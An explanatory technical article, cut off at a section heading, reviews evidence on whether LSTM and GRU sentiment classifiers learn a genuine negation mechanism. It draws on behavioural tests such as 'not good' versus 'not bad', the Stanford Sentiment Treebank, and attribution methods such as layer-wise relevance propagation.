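# How LSTM sentiment classifiers represent negation, and whether they learn a mechanism for it

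## What would count as a negation mechanism in a sentiment network?

Sentiment analysis is the task of determining from a text whether its writer thinks well or badly of something. A sentiment classifier automates this task. For example, it can compute a score for a film review and use that score to label the review positive or negative. In the 2010s many of these classifiers were recurrent neural networks, which process one word at a time and carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. The best-known recurrent design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM.

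Most words that matter for sentiment, such as "good" and "bad", are positive or negative on their own. Negators such as "not", "never" and "nothing" are awkward for any classifier because they mainly change how other words count. An LSTM that labels "not good" negative may be treating "not" as another negative word, may have stored "not good" as a familiar phrase, or may have learned an operation that applies to whatever follows "not". Only the last of these is a negation mechanism.

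### What a bag-of-words model cannot do

The usual baseline for an LSTM is a bag-of-words model. It holds one fixed weight w for each word in the vocabulary, adds up the weights of the words in the text, and adds a constant b, the bias:

```
score = b + w(word 1) + w(word 2) + … + w(word n)
```

A score above zero means positive and a score below zero means negative. Training sets the weights. The formula does not use word order, which is why the model is called a "bag of words".

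Such a model cannot label "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" correctly all at once. Correct labels would require four inequalities:

```
good:       b + w(good) > 0
bad:        b + w(bad) < 0
not good:   b + w(not) + w(good) < 0
not bad:    b + w(not) + w(bad) > 0
```

The inequalities for "good" and "bad" imply w(good) > w(bad). Those for "not good" and "not bad" share the term b + w(not), which cancels and leaves w(bad) > w(good). No choice of weights and bias satisfies both, so a model of this form cannot classify all four phrases correctly, however much training data it has.

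"Not bad" may not count as praise. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, point out that a film which is "not terrible" is only less bad than a terrible one. But the model fails even if it only has to score "not good" below "good" and "not bad" above "bad", because the first requires w(not) to be negative and the second requires it to be positive.

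Trained weights show the same thing. In *Compositional Matrix-Space Models for Sentiment Analysis*, Yessenalina and Cardie (2011) fitted a bag-of-words model to phrases from news articles. The model predicts five grades of sentiment, so only the order of the scores matters. "Not" received a weight of −0.42, "good" 1.51 and "bad" −1.42. "Not good" therefore scored 1.09, correctly lower than "good", but "not bad" scored −1.85, wrongly lower than "bad".

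A larger negative weight on "not" would make the labels correct for three of the four phrases. With no bias and weights of +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and −2 for "not", the scores are +1 for "good", −1 for "bad", −1 for "not good" and −3 for "not bad". The model gets "not good" right without anything resembling negation, so "not bad" is the better test. Socher and colleagues worried that their own network, which combines words along a parse tree, might just make every phrase with a negator very negative, so they built a separate test set of negated negative sentences to check.

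The proof covers models that add up word contributions and compare the total with a threshold. A nonlinear layer on top of the sum can get all four phrases right, since it can treat the total for "not" plus "bad" as a special case, but it still can't use word order. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives the example "it was not good, it was actually quite bad". Swapping "good" and "bad" reverses the sentiment but keeps the same words, so any model that starts from the sum must give both versions the same label.

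### How an LSTM lets one word act on another

An LSTM keeps two vectors as it reads: a cell state c, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state h, which feeds the next step and, at the end, the classifier. Each word enters as a vector x, its embedding. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, whose LSTM supplies much of the evidence on negation, write the update in six equations:

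```
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t−1} + b_o)       output gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t−1} + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t−1} + b_i)       input gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t−1} + b_g)    candidate update
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t            new cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                      new hidden state
```

Training sets the matrices W and V and the vectors b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Both states start at zero.

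*A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that a gate is so called because its value multiplies another value, blocking it at zero and passing it unchanged at one. The candidate g is what the current word might add to memory. The input gate sets how much of that candidate goes in, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory remains, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. The original LSTM of 1997 had no forget gate; Gers and colleagues added it later. After the last word, a linear layer turns the hidden state into a logit, or raw score, for each class, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

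If the gates were fixed at one and the candidate depended only on the current word, the cell state would be a running total with one fixed contribution per word, which is close to a bag of words. "Bad" would add the same amount whatever came before it. A working input gate changes this because it multiplies the candidate by a value that depends on the previous hidden state, which carries traces of earlier words. When "bad" follows "not", the "not" can therefore influence the gate, and with it how much "bad" adds to the cell state.

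A gate is never negative, so it can shrink a contribution but cannot reverse it. The network can reverse it indirectly if the gates close one entry of the memory and open another that has the opposite effect on the final score, or if the earlier state flips the candidate's sign inside the tanh. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Polarities of Tweets by Composing Word Embeddings with Long Short-Term Memory*, observed a third way in an LSTM with only two hidden units. In that network, "not" added both a positive and a negative component to memory, and a following "good" caused the forget gate to erase most of the positive one.

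All this makes negation possible for an LSTM. Whether training on reviews actually produces it is a separate matter. The same goes for the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative on which some of the most detailed studies rely. A GRU has no separate cell state. One gate, z, mixes the old state with a proposed new one, h′:

```
h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h′_t
```

Another gate controls how far the old state enters the proposal, so here too earlier words can multiply the effect of later ones.

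### Two datasets, and what accuracy hides

Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on one of two collections of English reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher and colleagues introduced, contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. A parser split each sentence into nested phrases, and three human judges rated each of the 215,154 distinct phrases on a scale from very negative to very positive. The binary version leaves out neutral sentences and has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. The phrase labels make SST valuable for studying negation because a researcher can look up how people rated "isn't a bad film" and how they rated "a bad film" on its own.

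The Yelp polarity dataset is far larger, but each review has only one label. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) assembled it from Yelp reviews in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, with 560,000 for training and 38,000 for testing, half positive and half negative. Reviews with one or two stars count as negative. Zhang and colleagues define positive reviews as those with three or four stars, which would leave out five-star reviews, while Murdoch and colleagues define them as those with four or five. The reviews average about 160 words, so a single "not bad" seldom decides the label.

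Simple models come close to recurrent ones on both SST and Yelp. On SST, Murdoch and colleagues report 87.2% accuracy for their LSTM and 83.2% for a bag of words. On Yelp, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 7.76% for a bag of words and 5.26% for an LSTM. A linear classifier with a separate weight for each of the 500,000 most frequent word sequences of up to five words did better than both, with an error of 4.36%, even though it has no rule for "not". When Murdoch and colleagues trained their own LSTM and a simpler model on the same data, the LSTM did better, with 4.6% error against 5.7%. The ranking therefore depends on the details of training, and neither ranking shows how the LSTM handles negation.

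In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp test review. Their GRU's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. This drop puts only a rough limit on what negation can contribute to accuracy on Yelp, because shuffling also breaks up phrases like "really awesome". *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data* (2016), a broader comparison of sentence representations, found almost no difference on supervised tasks between models sensitive to word order, which averaged 76.3, and models that ignore it, which averaged 76.6. Sentences that depend on word order may be rare, or the standard tests may contain too few of them.

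Two networks can have the same accuracy even though one has learned a general rule and the other relies on a shortcut, a regularity that holds in the test data but fails elsewhere. Negation is of interest for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, because we can predict fairly easily what a shortcut for it would get wrong, which is hard to do for most abilities.

### Three rival accounts

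On the *negative-word account*, "not" adds a fixed negative amount to the sentiment score, as it would in a bag-of-words model. Reviewers use "not" more when they complain, so training encourages the network to treat the word as negative.

Under the *stored-pair account*, the network stores familiar combinations, each with its own effect. It would treat "not good", "not bad" and "not worth" as separate items, much as the phrase-list classifier of Zhang and colleagues does.

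The *operator account* holds that the network has learned one computation that changes the contribution of the words after "not", including words that never followed "not" in training. Yessenalina and Cardie designed a model that works this way. It represents each word as a matrix and multiplies the matrices in word order, so "not" acts as a function on what comes next. After training, "not" changed the score of "good" from 2.81 to −0.16 and that of "bad" from −1.67 to −0.54, which no single weight could do. Both phrases ended up between "good" and "bad", so an operator can negate a word by shifting its score towards the other side, without fully reversing it.

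The accounts make different predictions:

| Test | Negative word | Stored pairs | Negation operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negatives, such as "not bad" | Score falls below that of "bad" | Score rises, but only for familiar pairs | Score rises for negative words in general |
| Combinations absent from training | Same drop as everywhere else | No effect beyond that of the separate words | Same kind of change as in familiar pairs |
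| Distance and scope (the stretch of text that the negator applies to) | Position of "not" makes no difference | Effect disappears when other words break up the stored phrase | Effect reaches across intervening words, then stops or fades |
| Removal of an internal component | No component for negation apart from ordinary valence | Some negated phrases suffer and others do not | Negation suffers across many words, while plain words keep their effect |

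Wang and colleagues generated negated phrases from the 1,000 most frequent positive and the 1,000 most frequent negative words in their tweets, and found that only 37.6% of the phrases occurred in the training text. They treat this figure as a ceiling for classifiers that rely on single words and word pairs, but a classifier that called every phrase with a negator negative would exceed it. It would get the negated positives right, about half of the set, without having seen any of them. High accuracy on unseen combinations therefore counts against the negative-word account only if the classifier is also accurate on the negated negatives alone.

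A network can also fall between storing word pairs and applying an operator. Entries in a list of word pairs are independent, and the *Primer* notes that a learner that has seen only "very good" can deduce nothing about "quite good". But an LSTM reads embeddings, which are often similar for words of similar meaning, so a network that had only memorised "not good" might also handle "not great". This kind of generalisation is a matter of degree, and the most informative test words are those least like any that followed "not" in training.

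### Behaviour, attribution and intervention

Behavioural evidence comes from giving a network chosen inputs, such as "not good" and "not bad", and recording the outputs. It can rule out some accounts. If "not" reliably raises the score of negative words and lowers the score of positive ones, the network is not treating it as just a negative word. Behavioural evidence reveals much less about the process inside the network, because a network that had memorised enough phrases could match a negation operator on any finite list of examples. Only broad testing makes memorisation an implausible explanation.

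Attribution methods divide the credit for a prediction among the words or phrases of the input. Murdoch and colleagues' contextual decomposition does this for whole phrases in an LSTM. Researchers can then subtract the scores of "not" and "bad" from the score of "not bad" to get an interaction, which measures what the combination itself adds. A large interaction is evidence against the negative-word account, but it does not distinguish between the other two, because a stored pair would also produce one. The scores also depend on how each method defines a contribution, so different methods can score the same word differently in the same network. Murdoch and colleagues conclude from such scores that their LSTM "learns a negation mechanism", which is a stronger claim than attribution alone can establish.

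An intervention means changing something inside the network and running it again. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo identified a few directions of the hidden state into which words like "not" push their GRU, and removed the state's component along those directions after every word. If negation then fails while "good" and "bad" keep their usual effects, the network needed that component for negation. Neither outputs nor attributions provide this kind of causal evidence. However, the removal may put the network into states it never reaches when processing ordinary text, so its effect should be compared with that of removing random directions. Intensifiers such as "extremely" also push this GRU's state along the same directions as "not", so a drop in overall accuracy after the removal reflects the loss of both negation and intensification.

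## Do recurrent models get both "not good" and "not bad" right?

At least one LSTM handles phrases like "not good" much better than phrases like "not bad". Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, put negators in front of positive and negative words and recorded how an LSTM trained on SST labelled the results. It correctly labelled most of the negated positive words negative, but it also labelled nearly all of the negated negative words negative. How serious this failure is depends on what people mean by phrases like "not bad", which are usually weaker than "good".

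### What people mean by negated phrases

Two simple rules for negation have been influential in sentiment analysis. Suppose a word w has a valence s, which is above zero for positive words and below zero for negative ones. Reversal flips the sign of s, while shifting moves s towards the other side by a fixed amount C:

```
reversal:   valence(not w) = −s
shifting:   valence(not w) = s − C   if w is positive
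            valence(not w) = s + C   if w is negative
```

The reversal rule goes back to Polanyi and Zaenen, whose *Contextual valency shifters* describes how context changes a word's base valence. Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011), in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, used shifting in a system that scores texts with dictionaries of rated words. The two rules differ most for strong words. If "excellent" has a valence of 0.9, "decent" has 0.3 and C is 0.8, reversal gives "not excellent" −0.9 and "not decent" −0.3, making "not excellent" much more negative. Shifting gives them 0.1 and −0.5, making "not decent" more negative.

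Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, compared both rules with the human ratings in SST. They collected 2,261 cases of a negator combined directly with a phrase, fitted the adjustable amounts on 1,845 of them and measured the average error on the other 416. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.280 for random guessing, 0.148 for reversal and 0.145 for shifting. Both rules therefore predict the ratings better than guessing, but only roughly. Allowing C to vary with the negator, and with whether the phrase was positive or negative, reduced the error to 0.139.

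The words after the negator matter too. When Zhu and colleagues let their best shifting rule also memorise the ratings of negated phrases from the training data, the error fell to 0.122. Socher and colleagues' neural network, which computes a representation of the whole phrase, reached 0.110. Adding memorisation therefore closed more than half of the gap between the best shifting rule and the network.

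Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, collected finer ratings of short phrases. They showed people four terms at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. A term's score is the share of times people chose it as most positive minus the share they chose it as most negative, so it runs from −1 to 1. Scores from two random halves of the responses had a correlation of 0.98, and the smallest difference people could reliably perceive was about 0.07.

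On average, negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 and raised those of negative words by 0.791. All 71 negated negatives scored perceptibly higher than the bare word, and 264 of the 265 negated positives scored perceptibly lower. The exception was "never better", which scored 0.666, higher than "better" alone. The effect of "never" was also inconsistent across other words. "Good" and "easy" had similar scores, 0.556 and 0.598, but "never good" scored −0.542 and "never easy" only −0.112. "Will not be" lowered positive words by 1.066 on average, "not" by 0.959 and "never" by 0.650, although the figures for "will not be" and "never" come from fewer than ten words each.

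Negated negatives tend to score near the middle of the scale. "Did not harm", for example, scored 0.194. "Not" raised negative words by an average of 0.735, and a shift of that size would make a word at −0.6 slightly positive but leave a word at −0.9 slightly negative.

A reading experiment had similar results. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, asked 78 people to place phrases on a scale between two opposites, such as "bad" and "good", and recorded their mouse movements. For negated phrases, the cursor first drifted towards the adjective, then turned towards its opposite about 700 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. Averaged over six pairs of opposites, the final ratings of negated adjectives were closer to the middle of the scale than those of the plain opposites. Another 55 people, who received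 no feedback on their ratings, showed the same pattern.

To match human judgments, a classifier should label "not good" negative and score "not bad" above "bad", usually as neutral or mildly positive. A test that accepts only "positive" for "not bad" is too strict.

### Early tests on tree-structured networks

The two negation tests in Socher and colleagues' 2013 paper allow for this difference. They are mainly of historical interest here, because the networks tested are recursive, not recurrent. A recursive network follows a parse tree instead of reading from left to right. It combines two neighbouring words or phrases into one vector, and repeats this until one vector represents the whole sentence. The tree therefore shows which words the negator applies to, whereas an LSTM has to infer this from word order.

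The networks differ in how directly one part of a phrase can act on the other. If b and c are the vectors of the two parts and p is the vector of the combination, the simplest network and the most successful one compute:

```
plain recursive network:          p = tanh( W[b; c] )
recursive neural tensor network:  p = tanh( [b; c]ᵀ V [b; c] + W[b; c] )
```

Here [b; c] is the two vectors joined end to end, and W and V are learned in training. In the plain network, the parts interact only because tanh is not linear. The extra term in the tensor network (RNTN) multiplies entries of b by entries of c, so "not" can directly change the effect of "good". A third network, the matrix-vector network, also allows multiplication, but gives every word its own matrix, much as Yessenalina and Cardie's model does. Socher and colleagues compared all three with a Naive Bayes classifier that uses pairs of adjacent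 words as features, which is close to a pure version of the stored-pair account.

For the first test, they took 21 positive sentences from the SST development set, wrote a negated version of each, and counted how often a model's label changed from positive to negative. For the second, they did the same with 21 negative sentences, but a model only had to give more weight to non-negative classes after negation to pass.

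| Model | Negated positive sentences | Negated negative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with word pairs | 19.0% | 27.3% |
| Plain recursive network | 33.3% | 45.5% |
| Matrix-vector network | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| RNTN | 71.4% | 81.8% |

The samples are small. The percentages in the first column correspond to 4, 7, 11 and 15 sentences out of 21. Those in the second column can't come from 21 sentences but would fit 11 or 22, so the number tested probably differs from the number stated.

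The criterion for negated negatives is also lenient, since a random change in the output would meet it about half the time. The plain and matrix-vector networks met it no more often than that. Negation changed the average positive activation by 0.35 in the RNTN and by no more than 0.01 in any other model, so only the RNTN gives good evidence of handling both directions. For instance, it labelled "not" and "dull" negative on their own but "It's definitely not dull" neutral. A network that simply counted negative words would have rated that sentence more negative than "dull" alone.

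Examples in Socher and colleagues' supplementary material show that some of the sentence pairs test more than negation. One pair changes "It's just incredibly dull" to "It's definitely not dull", which also removes the intensifier "incredibly". In one of the positive sentences, "a pretty amazing accomplishment" becomes "a failed accomplishment", which a bag-of-words model could get right from the weights of "amazing" and "failed".

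### An LSTM tested on constructed phrases

Arras and colleagues avoided such differences by building two-word phrases automatically, to supply clean examples for a study of attribution methods. Their bidirectional network has one LSTM that reads the text forwards and another that reads it backwards. A linear layer uses both final hidden states to choose among five classes, from very negative to very positive. On full SST sentences, the network's accuracy was 46.3% across the five classes and 82.9% when it only had to distinguish positive from negative.

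To find sentiment words, they ran the network on every word in its vocabulary and kept the 50 with the highest scores for "positive" and the 50 with the highest scores for "negative". This made it unlikely that a phrase would fail merely because the network did not recognise the sentiment word. For negators they started with a published list of 39 and kept the eight that the network labelled neutral on their own. They then combined negators with sentiment words and recorded the labels:

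| Phrase | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negator + positive word | 0% | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Negator + negative word | 18% | 81% | 1% | 0% |

The results for positive words are good by the human standard, particularly as neutral is a defensible label for a phrase like "never easy". They also show that the network did more than add up fixed weights on a single scale of sentiment. Each negator was neutral alone, so in a model that only added weights, a positive word could only raise the phrase's score from neutral. But the network labelled 60% of the phrases negative.

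For negated negative words, the network's labels are almost the opposite of human ratings. Raters found every negated negative in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data less negative than the word alone, but the network labelled only 1% of the negated negative phrases it was tested on neutral and none positive. It labelled 18% "very negative", although the sentiment words came from the "negative" class. Amplifiers such as "very" moved the same words into the "very negative" class in 24% of cases, so negators acted rather like weak amplifiers on negative words.

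Arras and colleagues concluded that the network mostly fails to detect negation in front of negative words, and they left these phrases out of their attribution study. The labels do not quite establish this, because a phrase could have become less negative without crossing into neutral. Under Socher and colleagues' more lenient criterion, that would have counted as a success. There is still a difference between the two directions, since most negated positive phrases moved past neutral to negative.

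It is less certain that the percentages apply to "not". For the attribution study, Arras and colleagues kept only the five negators that had turned at least 40% of the positive words negative: "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". They do not say at which step "not" was excluded. If the network did not label "not" neutral, none of the constructed phrases contained it.

The effect also depended heavily on the negator. The five negators that Arras and colleagues kept produced 213 negative phrases out of a possible 250. If they paired all eight negators with all 50 positive words, 60% of the 400 phrases is about 240, which leaves only about 27 out of 150 for the three negators they discarded. Odd phrasing may explain some of the difference. "Nobody brilliant" is hardly English, and there is no reason to expect a network trained on reviews to handle it well.

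### Two sentences the network misread

The network has the same weakness on real sentences. It labelled "it never fails to engage us" negative, although the phrase is praise. It correctly labelled "engages us" positive, and both "never engages us" and "fails to engage us" negative. It could therefore use "never" to turn a positive phrase negative, but did not use it to cancel "fails". Arras and colleagues suggest that the strong negative sentiment of "fails" overshadowed the effect of "never".

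The second sentence, "Ecks this one off your must-see list", is a pun that the network labelled very positive, apparently because of "must-see". Arras and colleagues then tried more ordinary negators. The network labelled "neither a must-see film" negative but "never a must-see film" very positive, the same label it gave "a must-see film".

This failure is in the direction the network usually handles well, and "never" was one of the five most reliable negators. If the network had learned one operation for "never", it should have applied it to "a must-see film" as well as to "engages us". Storing exact phrases doesn't explain the contrast either, since "neither a must-see film" is unlikely to appear in a review. Arras and colleagues propose that the network favours the types of construction in its training data. Its mechanism would then be somewhere between stored pairs and a general operator,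 though a handful of hand-written phrases isn't enough to establish this.

### Negation in sentences that defeat several classifiers

Constructed phrases are short and artificial, so they may not show how often negation causes errors in ordinary text. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained four classifiers on each of six English datasets and collected the test sentences that all four got wrong. The classifiers were a bag-of-words model, a bidirectional LSTM, and two built on ELMo and BERT, which are language models already trained on large amounts of text. BERT is a transformer, so it has no recurrence. Removing sentences with faulty labels left a challenge set of 836 sentences.

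Negation was present in 97 of what appear to be 1,113 shared errors before the removal, or about 9%. This is a share of the sentences that all four classifiers got wrong, not an error rate for the LSTM, and it leaves out negated sentences that the LSTM got wrong but BERT got right. The LSTM was also weak, scoring 37.5% on the five classes of SST, against 50.9% for the bag of words.

Barnes and colleagues made a more useful comparison, between correctly and incorrectly classified sentences with negation. No particular negator was harder than the others. The distance between negator and sentiment word hardly mattered, averaging 2.5 words in the correct cases and 2.7 in the incorrect ones. Negation of a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", occurred in 3% of the correct cases and 8% of the incorrect ones.

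The correctly and incorrectly classified sentences differed most in whether the negator's scope included the words carrying the sentiment. Those words lay outside the scope in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the incorrectly classified ones. Barnes and colleagues infer that classifiers learn to ignore most negators. The figures are compatible with this, but classifiers that applied negation and often did so incorrectly would produce much the same pattern, because their errors would show up only where negation affects the answer.

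For the same reason, high accuracy on sentences with a negator is weak evidence. *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (2022) calls a negation important only if removing it would change the sentence's sentiment, and a fair test has to report accuracy on those negations separately.

Barnes and colleagues report error rates for negation only for BERT. It got 76.1% of the challenge sentences with negation wrong when trained on whole SST sentences, and 61.4% wrong when trained on the labelled SST phrases. Labels on phrases probably do help with negation, since they show how "not" affects a few words at a time. But the comparison exaggerates the gain, because the sentence-trained BERT was one of the models used to select the challenge set, so by construction it gets every SST sentence in the set wrong.

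### Why is "not bad" harder?

Arras and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to frequency, because negated positives are probably more common than negated negatives, both in the training data and in English generally. Among the common phrases that Kiritchenko and Mohammad chose for rating, negated positives also outnumber negated negatives, 265 to 71. But the ratio is nearly the same for phrases with modal verbs such as "could" and "might", at 258 positives to 72 negatives. So the imbalance may arise because positive words are more common with any modifier, not because people avoid negating negative ones. Either way, a network would see "not good" more often than "not bad" and have more opportunity to learn it.

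Frequency explains the direction of the asymmetry and might explain why the network applied "never" to one positive phrase and not to another. It does not explain why negators made 18% of the negative phrases very negative, because if the network had simply not learned a combination, the negator should have left the label unchanged.

Another explanation comes from linguistics. Linguists call "bad" the marked term in a pair such as "good" and "bad", meaning that "good" is the default. "How good was it?" is a neutral question, while "How bad was it?" suggests that it was bad. "Not good" is a conventional way of saying "bad", but "not bad" can mean anything from mediocre to excellent. Human labels for negated negatives should therefore be milder and less uniform than those for negated positives.

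Markedness is a good reason not to expect many positive labels for phrases like "not bad", but it cannot explain the size of the gap. In the human ratings, the average shift was only about 15% smaller for negative words than for positive ones. The network could have classified "not bad" as neutral but hardly ever did.

The extra negativity makes more sense if the network treats a negator partly as a negative word. A small negative contribution could leave the negator itself in the neutral class but still push a negative word into the lowest class. This would also fit the sentence with "never fails", where two negative cues produced a negative label. But by the argument from neutral negators, a fixed negative weight cannot produce the 60% of negated positives that came out negative. Those require an interaction, and the network seems to have learned a one-sided one, in which a negator makes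 positive words negative but does little to make negative words less negative.

A shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain this. Socher and colleagues trained the RNTN on the same treebank, and it gave more weight to non-negative classes for about four in five negated negatives. SST therefore has enough examples for at least one network to learn something about the harder direction. However, the RNTN was given parse trees that marked the scope of each negator, and it was tested more leniently.

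## What can word-by-word explanations show about negation?

Labels show what a network does with a negated phrase but little about how it does it. Early attempts to look inside the network used pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on SST, and drew each phrase vector as a row of 60 coloured bars, one for each dimension. Adding a negator consistently changed the sign of some dimensions, although the pattern was less clear than for intensifiers such as "incredibly".

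Li and colleagues also placed words and phrases on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. "Not good" and "not nice" were among the negative words, and "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. They concluded that the network captures differences in how individual words combine with "not", rather than just applying "a fixed transform" for it.

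The map does not establish this. If "not" moved every phrase the same distance towards the negative side, as a negative word would, "good" would cross to that side and "bad" would become more negative, so both negated phrases would lie among the negative words. The sign changes in the bars would be better evidence if the same dimension fell when "not" preceded a positive word and rose when it preceded a negative one, but Li and colleagues don't describe such a comparison. They also chose the phrases themselves, so the pictures can't show how common either pattern is.

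Li and colleagues attribute the position of "not bad" to markedness, the asymmetry between words like "good" and "bad" in ordinary language. A simpler explanation is that the network got "not bad" wrong. In 2019, Arras and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had released, and it labelled nearly all negated negative phrases as negative.

### Turning a prediction into word scores

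Attribution methods replace such pictures with a number for each word. The simplest is gradient saliency, which measures how strongly the logit of a class c responds to a tiny change in a word's embedding x. Occlusion sets the whole embedding to zero and records how much the logit changes:

```
gradient saliency:   | ∂f_c / ∂x |   for each entry of x
occlusion:           f_c(text) − f_c(text with the word's embedding set to zero)
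```

Saliency is of little use for studying negation. It is an absolute value, so a high score for "not" does not show whether the word supports or counts against the class. Saliency can also miss the words that decide a label. A plain recurrent network trained by Li and colleagues correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" very negative, but saliency was concentrated on the second clause, which the network labelled positive when it stood alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear network.

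Occlusion scores do have a sign. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from SST sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. A negative score means the network does better without the word. For their bidirectional LSTM, one of the lowest scores, −0.88, went to "lacks" in a positive sentence that begins "what it lacks in originality it makes up for in intelligence". The network apparently took "lacks" as evidence of a negative review and gave too little weight to what followed. The blank left by an erased word may itself disrupt the network's prediction, which probably explains why occlusion was unreliable on a simple arithmetic test.

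Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the logit. It treats the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it down through the network until every word has a share. Where a unit z_j is a weighted sum of lower units z_i, each lower unit receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the sum. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a rule for these products. The gate gets nothing and the signal gets everything. Leaving out biases and a small stabilising term, the two rules are:

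```
weighted sum:    R_i = Σ_j ( z_i w_ij / z_j ) R_j
gated product:   R_gate = 0,   R_signal = R_product
```

The reasoning is that the gate has already had its effect by the time LRP starts. A gate near zero makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the layers above. This is a problem for studying negation, because gates are one of the main ways "not" can act on a later word. If "not" partly closes the input gate for "bad", LRP reduces the score of "bad" and gives "not" no credit for closing the gate. The problem also arises outside LSTMs. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that methods in this family generally treat parts of a network as constant to divide the logit into a sum.

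Researchers have chosen different rules for gates. *MambaLRP* (2024), which extends LRP to a newer kind of sequence model, treats half of each gated product as constant. When Arras and colleagues compared several rules on their LSTM in 2019, the choice made a large difference. They deleted up to three words from correctly classified sentences, starting with the highest-scoring words, and measured the fall in accuracy on a scale where random deletion counts as 0% and deletion guided by occlusion as 100%. The rule that assigns all relevance to the signal reached 97%, while the rule that splits it equally between gate and signal reached −3%. This is a good reason to use the first rule for finding influential words, but the experiment does not test whether that rule divides the credit properly between "not" and "good".

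### The score of "not" depends on the next word

Arras and colleagues (2017) used LRP to colour the words of SST sentences by their relevance for the class "very negative". In "don't waste your money" and "it's not horrible, just horribly mediocre", the negator had negative relevance, so it counted against the class. The negator had positive relevance when it was followed by words such as "worth", "funny" or "good".

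No fixed weight for "not" can produce this pattern. LRP scores each word in a bag-of-words model by its weight, so "not" would have the same score in every sentence. Adding a nonlinear function that always rises with the total could change how much "not" matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the result. A change of sign is therefore stronger evidence against the negative-word account than a change of size.

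As advice about a film, "don't waste your money" is thoroughly negative, and few readers would think "n't" makes it milder. A network that had stored the phrase as a typical complaint should have given "n't" a score in favour of "very negative". The actual score is what we would expect from a network that generally softens negative words after a negator, even where that doesn't fit. This slightly favours an operator over stored pairs, but it is only one sentence.

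Although LRP gives gates no relevance, the next word can change the score of "not" through the gates, which scale what "not" has left in memory. If "good" erases most of the positive component that "not" left there, as in Wang and colleagues' small network, LRP would give "not" a more negative total than it otherwise would.

The sign change could also have arisen another way, because Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional network. Its backward half processes "waste" before "n't" and can adjust its response to the negator. The sign change is therefore not direct evidence that an ordinary left-to-right LSTM changes how it processes the next word after "not".

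The coloured sentences are selected examples, and Arras and colleagues report no averages for the sign change. But they ranked the words of all 2,210 test sentences by their relevance for "very positive", and "n't" was among the ten lowest, along with "wrong" and "forgettable". So in at least some contexts, "n't" counted against "very positive" as strongly as openly negative words did. This is compatible with the sign change, since a negator may usually count as negative and count as positive only in front of negative words.

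### Average scores for negated positive words

The 2019 study gives averages, but only for negated positives. Arras and colleagues paired their five most reliable negators with positive words and computed LRP scores towards the negative class for the 213 two-word phrases that the network labelled negative. The negator scored 2.5 on average (standard deviation 0.3) and the positive word −1.4 (standard deviation 0.5). In 1,745 three-word phrases with an amplifier, like "never very good", the averages were 2.74 for the negator, −0.34 for the amplifier and −2.00 for the positive word.

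A bag-of-words model could produce exactly the same heat map, in which the negator contributes more towards "negative" than the positive word contributes against it. If "never" had a fixed weight of 2.5 towards the negative class and "brilliant" had −1.4, the total would be 1.1 and LRP would return the two weights. The negative-word account therefore predicts this pattern just as well as the operator account does.

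The network labelled each of these negators as neutral when the word appeared alone, which is evidence against fixed weights. That evidence comes from the labels and does not appear in the heat map. The averages are also selective, because they leave out every phrase in which the negator failed to produce a negative label.

Averages for negated negative words would have been more informative, because the negative-word and operator accounts predict opposite signs for the negator only in such phrases. Arras and colleagues left these phrases out, but the scores might still have been worth computing, because a negator can lower the logit for "negative" without changing the label. The heat map for "don't waste your money" suggests that this sometimes happens. Without these averages, the 2017 examples are the only LRP evidence on negated negative words, the harder direction.

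### How a joint effect becomes two word scores

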